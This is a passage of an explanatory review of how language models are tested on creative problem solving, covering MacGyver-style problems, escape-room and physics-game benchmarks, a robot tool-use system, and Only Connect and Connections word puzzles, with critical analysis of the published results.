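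The published figures also suggest that graders were inconsistent about which problems were unsolvable. They accepted at least one human solution as working for 88% of the 323 problems, which leaves at most 39 without one. Yet they accepted Claude 2's explanation that a problem was unsolvable about 53 times. So for at least 14 problems, they seem to have accepted both a working solution and an explanation of why none exists, which is more than the nine problems separating people from GPT-4.

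People tended to solve a problem perfectly or fail completely, while GPT-4 more often partly solved it. People did better on household problems and GPT-4 on gardening, farming and fishing. When the problem was to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room without touching it directly with the iron, people wrapped it in foil and ironed it. GPT-4 also wrapped the pizza but heated it with steam from a kettle, which the graders considered less efficient. In another problem, GPT-4 repelled aphids with garlic water, while people had no idea what to do, probably because they didn't know that garlic repels aphids rather than because they overlooked an alternative use for it.

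People also gained more from repeated attempts. Tian and colleagues collected about six answers per problem from people and from GPT-4. At least one human answer was correct on 98.8% of problems, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. Unlike answers from six different people, six samples from one model draw on the same knowledge.

### Errors and two remedies

Tian and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions by hand. The most common error (42.4%) was using a tool in a physically impossible way, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. The second most common was proposing a plan that didn't achieve the goal (17.7%), such as cutting up a comforter to save space when packing. GPT-4 also used tools it didn't have (16.9%), misjudged space, for example by putting a shoe box inside a DVD case (10.8%), and ignored stated constraints (9.5%).

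Most of these errors don't look like functional fixedness, which makes people overlook possible uses for an object. GPT-4's typical mistake was to propose uses that an object couldn't serve. However, Tian and colleagues analysed only solutions that failed, and overlooking a use could just as well lead to a solution that works inefficiently.

They then tried two prompting methods on 180 solvable problems. In step-wise reflection, the model writes a solution, checks whether each step is physically possible, and revises until it finds no further changes to make. In divergent-convergent thinking, the model lists what each object can be used for and whether that use would help before writing a plan.

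| Model | Prompt | Efficient | Inefficient | Infeasible | Answers "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain | 30.1% | 38.7% | 31.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | Reflection | 32.3% | 45.7% | 21.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | Divergent-convergent | 36.6% | 36.0% | 26.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 2 | Plain | 16.8% | 23.9% | 33.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude 2 | Reflection | 17.3% | 33.9% | 38.8% | 10.0% |
| Claude 2 | Divergent-convergent | 25.6% | 26.4% | 29.8% | 18.2% |
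| Llama 2 (13 billion) | Plain | 5.3% | 27.7% | 61.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | Reflection | 3.2% | 11.8% | 84.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | Divergent-convergent | 10.1% | 29.3% | 58.6% | 2.0% |

Reflection reduced GPT-4's infeasible solutions by 9.7 percentage points, but mostly replaced them with inefficient ones. Checking the steps seems to repair a plan without leading the model to a better one. Divergent-convergent thinking raised efficient solutions by 6.5 percentage points, or only about twelve problems. Its prompt also tells the model that some tools are not useful, so part of the improvement may come from that hint.

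Reflection made Llama 2 much worse, because the model always decided that its first answer was mistaken and changed it. Tian and colleagues also count reflection as a failure for Claude 2, since infeasible solutions became more common. But Claude 2's working solutions rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, almost as many as with the other method, because it gave up less often. Every problem in the experiment had a solution, so giving up less often could only help. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether either method would have helped GPT-4 with unsolvable problems, where it trailed people most.

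With the plain prompt, GPT-4's rate of efficient solutions was 30.1% on these 180 problems, against 18.9% on the full set. The 180 exclude the problems from the error analysis, all of which GPT-4 had failed, but this exclusion explains less than four points of the gap. The rest may be due to chance or different grading. It is larger than the improvement from either remedy, so the comparison between prompts is more reliable than any single percentage.

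### Later runs

Qian and colleagues tried a more elaborate version of the second remedy in 2026, before building CreativityBench. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 *MacGyver* tasks, once with a direct prompt and once with detailed instructions. In the detailed version, they asked the model to list the tools, divide them into parts, infer each part's physical properties, work out what uses those properties allow, and then justify every step and check the constraints. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

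The structured prompt raised feasibility only from 3.44 to 3.52 and physical grounding (the accurate use of objects' properties) only from 3.44 to 3.54. It did worse than the direct prompt on creativity. In paired comparisons of physical grounding, GPT-5.2 chose the structured answer in 47% of cases and the direct one in 41%, which is close to a tie on 100 tasks.

Qian and colleagues conclude that models lack knowledge of affordances in a form they can flexibly recombine, and that a better reasoning procedure won't supply it. The pilot suggests that this procedure wasn't what GPT-4.1-mini needed. It is weaker evidence that the model lacked knowledge, because they didn't separately test whether it knew the relevant properties. Asking a model to justify every step may also push it towards safe answers, which would explain the lower creativity even if the model had the knowledge.

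Other recent studies use *MacGyver* as one test among several. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran 250 of its prompts on OLMo and Pythia, two families of small models whose training data are public. It defined novelty as the harmonic mean of quality, which GPT-4o graded, and originality, the share of a response's short word sequences that don't occur in the training data. The best model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, came close to the benchmark's reference solutions on originality (0.56 against 0.60 for five-token sequences) but was far below them on quality (0.62 against 0.91). Because the originality score depends only on wording, it can be high for a familiar solution phrased in a new way and low for an unusual use of an object described in stock phrases.

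*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde et al., 2026) also used *MacGyver*, as one of ten creativity benchmarks to test small Qwen3 models trained on the word-association game Codenames. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly on eight of the ten.

Later studies also change what the test measures. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses 300 solvable problems and leaves out the unsolvable ones, the category where people had beaten GPT-4. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) scores answers on feasibility, safety and effectiveness instead of the original six categories. Current frontier models don't seem to have published scores on the full benchmark with human graders, so we can't tell how far models have moved from GPT-4's 62.4%.

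### Choosing a substitute from a list

A multiple-choice test avoids the need for graders. In a 2023 experiment by Yiu and colleagues, people and models had to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is a misleading option because it is associated with compasses but can't guide a curve. Adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. Yiu and colleagues took this as a sign that learning from text may not be enough for inventing tools. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) object that nobody concludes children can't invent tools, even though the gap between children and adults was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and children.

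Gjerde and colleagues wrote twenty new questions, so that models couldn't have seen them in training, and included two red herrings in each. In one question, the solver has to hammer in a nail without a hammer. The right choice is a saucepan, because it is heavy, solid and flat. One of the wrong choices is a screwdriver, which a solver who follows word associations will tend to pick.

A hundred people in the UK averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower when it had to name an object immediately, but 85% when prompted to evaluate each object first. GPT-3.5 scored far lower. The immediate answers therefore understated what GPT-4o could work out. The 2023 scores may be too low for the same reason, if those models also had to answer immediately.

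In a second experiment, adding five objects to each question made people and models significantly less accurate, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well above chance. Showing the options as pictures made little difference to people or GPT-4o but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy.

Scores on these multiple-choice questions can't be compared with scores on *MacGyver*, because the options already include the substitute object, such as a saucepan to use as a hammer. The solver has to recognise a good substitute but doesn't have to think of a plan. Every question also has an answer, so it is never correct to say that the task is impossible.

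## Finding unusual tool uses by exploring: escape rooms, physics games and robots

A solution to a *MacGyver* problem is only written down, so a grader has to imagine whether the tape would hold the chopsticks together. In an interactive test, the system acts, sees what happens, and then decides what to do next. It may have to find the objects before it can use them and work out what needs doing, as in an escape room, where the useful objects aren't marked. A failed attempt also gives it information that a written plan can't.

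An agent that can try things can partly make up for a lack of insight with persistence. Given ten tools and a locked box, it can try all ten, so most interactive benchmarks count or limit the attempts. The log of actions is also better evidence of a missed alternative than a final answer, because it shows whether the agent ever tried the better strategy. CreativityBench's interactive mode is more limited, since models can ask for descriptions of objects but can't try them out.

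### How EscapeBench works

*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) turns online escape-room games into text. It has 36 settings, made from twelve games with three versions each. A game has scenes (connected places), items (things that stay in a scene, such as a safe) and tools (things the agent can carry in a bag). At each turn the program describes the scene and lists the tools in the bag. The agent can then move to a neighbouring scene, click on an item, apply a tool to an item, type a string such as a door code, or craft a new tool from two others.

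The agent is told only to escape, so it has to discover the intermediate goals itself. Even a perfect player needs about 108 actions on average. Roughly 34 actions per game are key steps, which the player can't skip.

Each game has three versions with the same solution but different descriptions. In one game, the player must connect a set of gears with a leather belt. The easy version mentions that the belt would be good for transmission, while the normal version gives only its length and toughness. The difficult version also removes the feedback that something could be assembled in the gears. Agents generally needed more actions and hints in the harder versions, much as people did worse on the candle problem when the objects' names were not underlined.

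An agent makes progress when it completes a key step or collects a new tool. After 50 consecutive actions without progress, the program gives the agent a hint that states where to go and what to do there, and repeats the hint until the agent follows it. Every game therefore ends in an escape, and the main scores are the number of hints and the total number of actions. Because the hints give the solution away, their number shows how often an agent got stuck but not whether a vaguer hint would have been enough. The hints also follow a fixed order, so an agent that is stuck on a safe but skipped an earlier step in another room gets the hint for the earlier step.

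### The fingerprint on the mirror

One puzzle involves a pestle, some chalk, a roll of tape and a dirty mirror. The solution goes like this:

1. Grind the chalk into powder with the pestle.
2. Put the powder on the mirror and blow away the loose dust, which leaves a visible fingerprint.
3. Lift the fingerprint off with the tape.
4. Use it to open a safe that requires a fingerprint.

Qian and colleagues asked two models what they would do with these objects. GPT-4o suggested drawing on the mirror with the chalk to reveal a hidden message, cleaning the mirror with the pestle, and taping down any loose pieces. Llama-3.1-70B suggested scraping off the dirt, drawing a pattern and reflecting light with the mirror. Neither suggested using one tool on another, such as grinding the chalk with the pestle.

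This may not be functional fixedness, even though chalk is usually for drawing, because the published case lists only the three tools and the mirror. If the models saw nothing else, they had no reason to want a fingerprint, and the solution fails the derivability condition for a missed alternative. A player who has already found the safe is much more able to derive it.

Another case has an eight-digit lock, a license plate reading "May California 2011" and a magazine marked "CA 06". The gold answer is 05062011, with 06 replacing California. GPT-4o put the 06 at the end. Llama-3.1-70B answered "05 06 2011", which matches the gold answer except for the spaces, even though the paper uses these cases to argue that both models struggle.

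### What 15% progress means

The first models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did much worse than people. The table shows four of the twelve.

| Player | Hints per game | Actions per game | Progress before the first hint | Key steps that needed a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4.3 | 258 | 59.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 29.0% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 24.8% | 24.3% |
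| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.5 | 982 | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 | 1,950 | 6.5% | 54.4% |

Qian and colleagues report 15% average progress without hints. This matches the share of key steps and tools that a model obtained before its first hint, averaged over all twelve models. It does not measure how much of the game models could solve, because they could make further progress on their own after a hint. GPT-4o first got stuck about a quarter of the way through, but it needed hints for only about a quarter of the key steps in the whole game and completed the rest itself.

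The agents' working memory also held only the last ten steps, a limit that people didn't have. An agent lost any earlier clue unless it went back to look at it, so forgetting may explain some of the gap between models and people.

The published errors support the same conclusion. All the models sometimes repeated an action that had just failed. GPT-4o tried a bunch of keys on a license plate held on by four screws. Gemini 1.5 Pro clicked on a safe with a slot, then left without trying the right card, which was in its bag. It fairly clearly missed an alternative, but putting a card in a slot is an ordinary use. Relative to the number of steps of each kind, models needed hints most often for crafting tools and typing codes, and only crafting has much to do with unusual uses.

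### An agent that keeps a list

Qian and colleagues then built EscapeAgent, which adds two modules to the basic agent. Reflection keeps a list of unsolved tasks and the actions that have failed on each. Foresight runs whenever the agent finds a new task or tool. It prompts the model to propose uses for the tools in the bag, and the agent tries any that seem plausible.

With both modules, GPT-4o needed 5.0 hints per game instead of 10.3, and 453 actions instead of 724. Its progress before the first hint rose from 25% to 47%. Llama-3.1-70B needed 7.9 hints instead of 14.5. Weaker models gained less, and Yi-1.5-34B still needed 22.6 hints, down from 24.0.

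On the twelve games of normal difficulty, GPT-4o used 9.8 hints with neither module, 6.8 with Reflection alone, 7.2 with Foresight alone and 5.0 with both. Reflection mostly keeps records, so a good part of the original deficit seems to have come from GPT-4o losing track of things. Foresight also helped, and on its own it got GPT-4o further before the first hint (49%) than Reflection did (37%).

The basic agent was more likely than EscapeAgent to succeed on its first attempt with an item, but EscapeAgent was more likely to succeed within ten attempts, apparently because its modules made it more thorough.

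### Escape rooms in pictures

*VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in twenty escape rooms that they see as images. The best route through a room takes 27 actions on average, and a run ends after 300. People escaped in 82.5% of runs, GPT-4o in 3.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate is 6.3% in one table and 6.7% in another; 6.7% fits four escapes in sixty runs.

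Adding memory and reasoning modules raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 25.0%. When Lim and colleagues also gave hints after 30 actions without progress, Claude escaped 90% of the time and GPT-4o 95%.

The gap between people and models is wider in VisEscape than in EscapeBench, partly because an agent that gets most of the way out still scores zero. But VisEscape is a weaker test of unusual tool use because it lists the available actions at every step, such as unlocking something with a key, so the agent chooses a use instead of thinking of one. Most failures came at visual puzzles whose answers open code locks. The low scores are mainly evidence that models struggle to explore a room and connect its clues.

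Results also vary greatly between escape rooms. In *EscapeCraft* (2025), another three-dimensional game, GPT-4o escaped 81% of the time on average, though it did worse than people.

One VisEscape experiment gives some reason to expect better results from current models. In it, a language model read captions of the images and chose the actions. Replacing an ordinary model with one of the same architecture trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised the escape rate from 1.7% to 10.3% without hints, and from 35% to 80% with them. However, a short literature search found no runs of 2026 models on EscapeBench or VisEscape. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tests sixteen models on 270 escape-room puzzles, but its agents call software tools with the correct parameters to produce a final value. That seems closer to following a chain of dependencies than to finding a new use for an object.

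### Letting physics do the grading

*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) introduced the Virtual Tools game, in which the player has to get a red object into a green area of a two-dimensional world. The player chooses one of three unfamiliar shapes and places it somewhere in the scene. The program then switches on gravity and collisions, and the player can only watch. If the attempt fails, the player resets the scene and tries again.

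The game has no reference answer. Any placement that gets the red object into the green area counts, whether the shape works as a bridge, a wedge, a weight or a catapult. The designers can still rule out easy solutions by prohibiting placement in some regions or changing the layout. In one level, a player first tried to build a bridge, then realised that the ball had to be launched, and after several more attempts launched it by hooking a tool around a ledge.

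In the first experiment, 94 people each tried 14 levels and could give up on a level after two minutes. On average, they solved 81% of the levels and made about 4.5 attempts per level. The share of people who solved a level ranged from 31% for the hardest to 100% for the easiest.

Allen and colleagues compared them with a computer model called "Sample, Simulate, Update" (SSUP), which is not a language model. It works in three stages:

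- **Sample.** The model picks a movable object and considers placing a tool above or below it.
- **Simulate.** It runs four imagined versions of that action in a physics engine with some randomness in the collisions. If the average result is good enough, it takes the action in the game. If it has considered several actions without finding a good one, it takes the best so far.
- **Update.** It uses both imagined and real results to shift its search towards promising tools and positions.

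The model scores an imagined action by

R = 1 − d / d₀,

where d is the closest that the red object gets to the green area, averaged over the four simulations, and d₀ is the closest it would get with no tool at all. If the ball would otherwise stop 10 units away and the simulations bring it within 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, then d is 5 and R is 0.5.

SSUP needed an average of 4.24 attempts per level, close to the human average, and the levels that were hard for people tended to be hard for it too (the correlation between its solution rates and people's was 0.86). Removing any of its three stages made it fit human performance less well. A reinforcement learning system trained on 4,500 random levels, which did not simulate its actions, did barely better than random placement, so training on similar levels evidently did not make up for the lack of simulation.

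In a level called Falling (A), the player has to tip a ball out of a container. Placing a tool underneath does this reliably, and SSUP soon found that solution. Many people missed it and tried to flip the container by dropping something on it from above, which is harder and took them more attempts. Because the simulator accepts both solutions, the difference shows up in the number of attempts but not in the success rate.

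SSUP also has weaknesses. In one hypothetical level, the player has to catapult a ball over a barrier to hit another ball. SSUP solved it only 8% of the time, because knocking a different ball slightly closer to the goal scored better than most catapult shots. SSUP could not set getting the ball over the barrier as a goal in itself.

More recent work tests language models in similar games. *DeepPHY* (2025) has vision-language models act in six physics environments, including versions of Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) places Virtual Tools among the early benchmarks of this kind and notes evidence that language models have trouble with physical dynamics even when they do well on common-sense tasks. The literature search found no results for 2026 language models on the Virtual Tools levels.

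### A robot and a surfboard

*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could plan unusual tool uses for a real robot. The system, RoboTool, uses GPT-4 in four roles. The Analyzer identifies what makes the task difficult, the Planner writes a plan, the Calculator works out positions, and the Coder turns the plan and positions into a program.

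In one task, a four-legged robot has to get from one sofa to another. The input includes the objects' positions and sizes and the widest gap the robot can cross, 0.1 metres. The Analyzer calculates that the first sofa ends at 0.75 metres and the second begins at 1.15, so the gap is 0.4 metres. The Planner rejects a strip of cloth as too thin and small, and proposes pushing a surfboard across the gap as a bridge.

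The table gives success rates over ten runs per task.

| Task | Unusual use | Simulation | Simulation without the Calculator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a milk carton | Hammer as a hook | 90% | 0% | 70% |
| Grasp a distant can | Stick pushes the can onto paper, which the robot pulls closer | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Press a distant button | Magnetic blocks joined into a stick | 80% | 80% | 80% |
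| Cross between sofas | Surfboard as a bridge | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Climb a high sofa | Boxes as steps | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Lift a heavy cube | Surfboard and yoga roller as a lever | 80% | 30% | 90% |

The average was 87% in simulation and 77% on the real robots. Xu and colleagues evaluated the four-legged robot's simulated runs from the generated code and with human judges, so the simulation figures do not depend only on what happened in a physics simulator.

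Removing the Calculator mainly added numerical errors. A robot that aims a hammer a few centimetres off target fails, although a grader reading "hook the carton with the hammer" would probably have accepted the plan. A robot with a good idea can therefore score low on a physical test. Some of the real robots' failures had even less to do with planning, as when the four-legged robot fell off a soft sofa.

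Xu and colleagues also checked whether the system used tools unnecessarily. They wanted plans that handled as few objects as possible, so when the gap was small enough to step across, the system should walk rather than build a bridge. The full system mostly did, but without the Analyzer it tended to use a tool anyway. A benchmark in which every problem needs an unusual solution would not reveal this error.

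RoboTool explores less than an escape-room agent because GPT-4 receives a full description of the scene and writes the whole program before the robot moves. The program can check an object's position along the way, but GPT-4 cannot revise the plan after a failure. The tests date from 2023, so they don't show what current models could plan.

### What each kind of test accepts

These tests differ in how they decide that a solution works, and so in which good solutions they reject.

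| Kind of test | What decides | Can an unforeseen solution succeed? | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described plan (*MacGyver*) | A grader's judgment | Yes, if the grader believes it | Accepting a plan that would fail, or rejecting one that would work |
| Scripted game (EscapeBench, VisEscape) | A list of valid actions | No | Rejecting a sound idea that nobody programmed |
| Physics simulator (Virtual Tools) | Simulated mechanics | Yes, within the permitted actions | Accepting a solution that works only in simplified physics |
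| Real robot (RoboTool) | What actually happens | Yes, within the robot's skills | Failing a good plan because of a bad measurement or movement |

In EscapeBench, a sound idea can fail because the script doesn't include it. One sample object is a rusty key that must be made usable before it can open a safe, and the program accepts only lubricant for this. Rubbing the key with soap or scraping off the rust with a coin would have no effect. Yet soap would be a reasonable lubricant, and another EscapeBench puzzle uses it to loosen a rusty zipper. Scraping might work too, and Qian and colleagues describe a similar solution, from a puzzle that GPT-4o wrote, as partly creative.

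This example is hypothetical, but a real case would do more harm than waste an action. EscapeAgent's Reflection module would record the soap as a failed attempt that the agent should not repeat. If the agent then ran out of ideas, it would get a hint, and the benchmark would count this as a failure to find a sound idea, even though the agent had already found one.

The human baseline only partly corrects for this. People play the same scripted game, so they also lose points for ideas it wasn't programmed to accept. But nearly all of EscapeBench's human players had been in escape rooms before, and experienced players know that such games usually have one intended use for each object.

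A scripted game can reject actions that should have worked, and a simulator avoids this problem only for the actions it models. A Virtual Tools player can place a shape anywhere that isn't prohibited, but can't tie two shapes together or hold one in place. RoboTool's arm can open and close its gripper and move to a position, so it would have to tie a knot using only those movements. Adding more actions would allow more strategies, but would make the search longer and the physics harder to simulate accurately. For a scripted game, it is easier to have people read the log of rejected actions and add the ones that should have worked.

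## Word-grouping puzzles with misleading clues

A well-made puzzle that asks players to sort sixteen words into four groups has only one correct answer, so scoring against that answer won't mark a sound alternative wrong, as scoring against an escape-room script can. A player may still find four words with a good link and be wrong, because the other twelve can't then form three valid groups. The setter plants tempting groups like this, and the player has to give them up, so the puzzles are a natural place to look for fixation.

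### How one false group spoils a wall

On the *Only Connect* wall described earlier, Churchill, Marx and Castro suggest a false group of historical figures. Castro belongs with the gay villages and Churchill with animals from advertisements, because a British insurance company of that name has a bulldog as its mascot. Marx belongs to a third group. (On another wall, Churchill is an English playwright, alongside Bolt, Bond and Coward.)

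The three words come from three different groups, so a player who puts them together can get at most one of the four groups right. A smaller mistake, such as swapping two words between groups, makes two groups wrong. Nobody can get exactly three groups right, because the four remaining words must then form the fourth group. A player can therefore get the last group without seeing what connects its words.

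There are 1,820 ways to choose four words from sixteen, then 495 ways to choose four from the remaining twelve, and 70 ways to choose four from the last eight. Multiplying these counts every arrangement 24 times, since the order of the four groups doesn't matter. The number of different arrangements is

(1,820 × 495 × 70 × 1) / 4! = 2,627,625.

Finding one correct group reduces the number of possible arrangements to 5,775, finding two reduces it to 35, and finding three leaves only one. It therefore helps to start with words that fit only one group. If the first group is wrong, none of the 5,775 remaining arrangements is the solution, and the player has to go back.

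### GPT-4 on the television walls

Alavi Naeini and colleagues kept 494 of their 618 walls for testing. The contestants had solved 285 of these, and GPT-4 solved 6 without any worked examples. GPT-4 found 239 of the 1,976 groups. Random sorting would find about four, so it wasn't simply guessing. With between one and ten solved walls added to the prompt, GPT-4 solved between three and seven walls.

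The test conditions made the task harder for GPT-4. The experimenters limited its answer to 144 tokens, enough to write out the sixteen words but with little room to try a group and abandon it. Contestants on the programme can propose a group and learn whether it is right. Some of GPT-4's errors were also unrelated to misleading clues. With three examples in the prompt, 6.6% of its groups included words that weren't on the wall, and another 4.4% were in the wrong format.

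To find out how much the red herrings mattered, Alavi Naeini and colleagues made two easier sets of walls. In one set, they kept each wall's first group and replaced the other three with groups from three different walls. This removes most of the false groups, because a setter designs them around a particular set of sixteen words. For the other set, they used WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, to build groups of near-synonyms such as *gibe*, *shaft*, *jibe* and *barb*.

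The table gives the number of walls solved out of 494, with the number of correct groups in brackets. E5 and FastText, which are not chatbots, represent each word as a list of numbers, and a clustering program then groups the words with the most similar numbers.

| Solver | Original walls | Swapped groups | WordNet groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 285 (1,405) | Not tested | Not tested |
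| GPT-4, no examples | 6 (239) | 59 (595) | 471 (1,926) |
| GPT-4, three examples | 5 (272) | 62 (649) | 279 (1,537) |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0 (114) | 5 (274) | 337 (1,522) |
| E5 with clustering | 1 (89) | 8 (249) | 224 (1,259) |
| FastText with clustering | 0 (80) | 13 (236) | 195 (1,173) |

### Does swapping isolate fixation?

Alavi Naeini and colleagues expected scores to rise as they removed the red herrings, and scores did rise. But they removed them by swapping groups between walls, which changes more than whether a false group is present. Duncker's comparison was convincing because he changed only whether the tacks were in the box.

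In particular, it changes how far apart the groups are. A setter who wants to mislead people picks groups with overlapping meanings, which are harder to separate even for somebody who never considers a false group. The clustering results suggest that this matters. E5's correct groups rose from 89 to 249, or 2.8 times, while GPT-4's rose from 239 to 595, or 2.5 times. The clustering program only measures distances, so it improved because the distances had become more helpful, not because it stopped fixating on a false first idea.

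Psychologists use "fixation" to mean being unable to leave the strongest association, not just following it. On one wall, a clustering program placed *Rembrandt* near the other Dutch painters when it belonged with brands of toothpaste. A red herring is supposed to cause this kind of mistake, but the mistake alone doesn't show that the program was fixated, and a total score can't distinguish fixation from simply following the strongest association.

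The WordNet walls are even less useful as a test of fixation, because they also remove the need for cultural knowledge, such as the names of professional snooker players and female Radio 1 DJs, and replace the programme's mixture of puns, missing words and trivia with plain synonyms. GPT-4 got 356 more groups right on the swapped walls than on the originals, and another 1,331 on the WordNet walls. It still missed 70% of the groups on the swapped walls, so most of its trouble seems to have come from something other than the setters' false groups, though swapping can create a few new ones by accident.

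In the WordNet column, adding three worked examples to the prompt unexpectedly lowered GPT-4's score from 471 walls to 279, while ten examples raised GPT-3.5's from 337 to 428. GPT-4's drop of 192 walls, on puzzles with hardly any red herrings, is far larger than the 53 it gained from swapping. Small differences between versions need careful interpretation because changing the prompt alone can shift scores this much.

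A cleaner experiment would replace Castro with Le Marais, a gay village in Paris that doesn't share its name with a politician, and keep the other fifteen words. Three groups would stay the same, and the fourth would keep its link. If a model then solved the wall more often, the false group probably caused some of its earlier failures. Counting how often the model put Churchill, Marx and Castro together on the original wall would also help, because a model that fails without ever grouping them wasn't misled by that red herring.

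### Connections, one group at a time

The *New York Times* launched a similar daily game, Connections, in June 2023. The player submits one group of four words at a time. The game confirms a correct group and reveals when a guess has three of the words right, but not which three. The player loses after four wrong guesses. Each group's colour shows its difficulty, from yellow (easiest) to purple (hardest).

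In *Missed Connections*, Todd, Merino and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 250 of these puzzles, with the same feedback but five wrong guesses allowed. The model solved 29.2% of them, or 38.9% when prompted to explain its reasoning first. Its training data ended in April 2023, before the game existed, so it can't have memorized the answers.

The success rate depended heavily on the first guess.

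| GPT-4 Turbo's prompt | First guess correct | Three of four words correct | First guess otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.6% | 13.7% | 2.4% |
| With reasoning | 58.1% | 23.1% | 14.4% |

Todd and colleagues attribute this partly to "rabbit holes", in which the model gets three words right and then spends all its remaining guesses trying to fix that group. This is closer to fixation than anything in the television results, because the model continues with the same idea after being told it is wrong.

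But persisting after a near miss isn't obviously a mistake. The right group is then one of 48, because the player has to replace one of the four guessed words with one of the other twelve. Someone who can see which word is doubtful should keep trying. A player who can't would do better to look for a different group first, because solving it takes four words off the board. If the model could have found such a group, it missed a better option, judged by the number of guesses used. The table doesn't show how often this happened, because harder puzzles lead both to bad first guesses and to eventual failure.

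Todd and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had to submit all four groups together and learned only whether the whole answer was right. The plain prompt's score hardly changed (25.6%), but the score with reasoning fell from 38.9% to 23.5%. Reasoning seems to have helped GPT-4 Turbo find individual groups or use the feedback more than it helped the model fit the whole board together, which is the step that exposes red herrings.

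In an earlier experiment, GPT-3.5 reportedly solved 65% of the first 60 puzzles. When Todd and colleagues repeated it with the words in random order, the model solved 3.3%. The original experimenters had listed the words group by group, so a model could succeed by copying them out four at a time. Todd and colleagues also got exactly 65% when they listed the words by group.

### Kinds of knowledge and a human comparison

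*Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 438 Connections puzzles. The models had one attempt at each puzzle and had to give all four groups at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 79 puzzles (18%). GPT-4o solved 65, Llama 3.1 405B solved 47, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 24 and Mistral Large 2 solved 21. These success rates are lower than Todd and colleagues' partly because the models had no second chance.

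Three linguists also classified all 1,752 groups by the main kind of knowledge needed. The table lists the kinds in order of model performance, best first.

| Knowledge needed | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Relations of meaning, such as synonyms | *followers, lemmings, puppets, sheep* (conformists) | 1,045 |
| Encyclopedic facts | *Globe, Mirror, Post, Sun* (newspapers) | 266 |
| Associations | *Mars* and *strawberry* (things that are red) | 137 |
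| Sound, spelling or word structure | *answer, two, wrist, wrong* (silent W) | 44 |
| Multiword expressions | *ant, drill, island, opal* (fire ___) | 168 |
| Word form and meaning together | *book, gram, in, tube* (ends of social media names) | 92 |

No model reached 50% on any kind, counting only groups that it both sorted and explained correctly. The low scores on multiword expressions make some sense, because thinking about what an opal is doesn't lead to the phrase *fire opal*. But the setters tend to put such groups in purple, so the ranking may partly reflect how obscure they made the links. The classification also doesn't show whether a model lacked the phrase or failed to retrieve it.

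Samadarshi and colleagues then compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people under the one-attempt rule. Twelve novices played 100 of the puzzles between them and solved 18, while Claude solved 12 of the same puzzles. Claude still found slightly more groups on average (1.52 against 1.37), because novices more often found none. Five regular players attempted 50 puzzles and solved 32, while Claude solved 10. These "expert" players were a small group of keen amateurs who knew the researchers.

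Claude got exactly three groups right in 17 of the 438 puzzles. This would be impossible if it had used every word once, but it repeated words or left some out, which the humans' answer form prevented. In those 17 puzzles, it had done all the difficult work and failed only to copy down the last four words. Counting those puzzles as solved would raise its total from 79 to 96, or 22% of all the puzzles.

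Of the 79 puzzles Claude solved, it gave a correct reason for all four groups in at most 23. It correctly sorted and explained exactly three groups in 53 puzzles, many more than the 17 in which it correctly sorted only three. This is roughly what we would expect if Claude often found three groups and put the leftover words in the fourth under a made-up heading. A solved puzzle is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Claude found four separate connections.

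Samadarshi and colleagues distinguish two ways the puzzles mislead. The first is a false category, as on the Churchill wall. In a Connections puzzle with *whole*, *skim* and *soy*, Gemini 1.5 Pro grouped the three as "Milk" with an unrelated fourth word. *Whole* belonged with kinds of numbers, *skim* with ways of touching lightly, and *soy* with sauces in Chinese cooking. The second is a real category that more than four words seem to fit. One puzzle had five words that suggest Christmas, including *candy cane*, which belonged with things that have stripes. Every model except Claude put *candy cane* in the Christmas group.

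The milk error is better evidence of a red herring's effect than any of the totals, because the wrong group is the one the words suggest. The error is also easy to catch, since only three words fit the category and a solver who can't find a fourth has good reason to drop it. Gemini seems to have kept "Milk" and added a fourth word that didn't fit.

### How later models overtook these results

Lech Mazur, a software entrepreneur, created a Connections benchmark in 2024 with 267 puzzles and three prompts. GPT-4 Turbo led with 31.0, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 27.3. By February 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 90.7, and Mazur considered the benchmark nearly saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models. His scores may include partial credit, so o1 may have solved fewer than nine puzzles in ten, but partial credit can't explain such a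 large rise.

Mazur then made an extended version by adding up to four trick words to each puzzle that don't belong to any of the groups. With four of them, the number of possible answers rises from 2.6 million to about 12.7 billion, because the solver also has to decide which four of the twenty words to leave out. The solver also can't get the last group by elimination, because eight words remain after the first three groups are found, and there are 70 ways to pick four of them.

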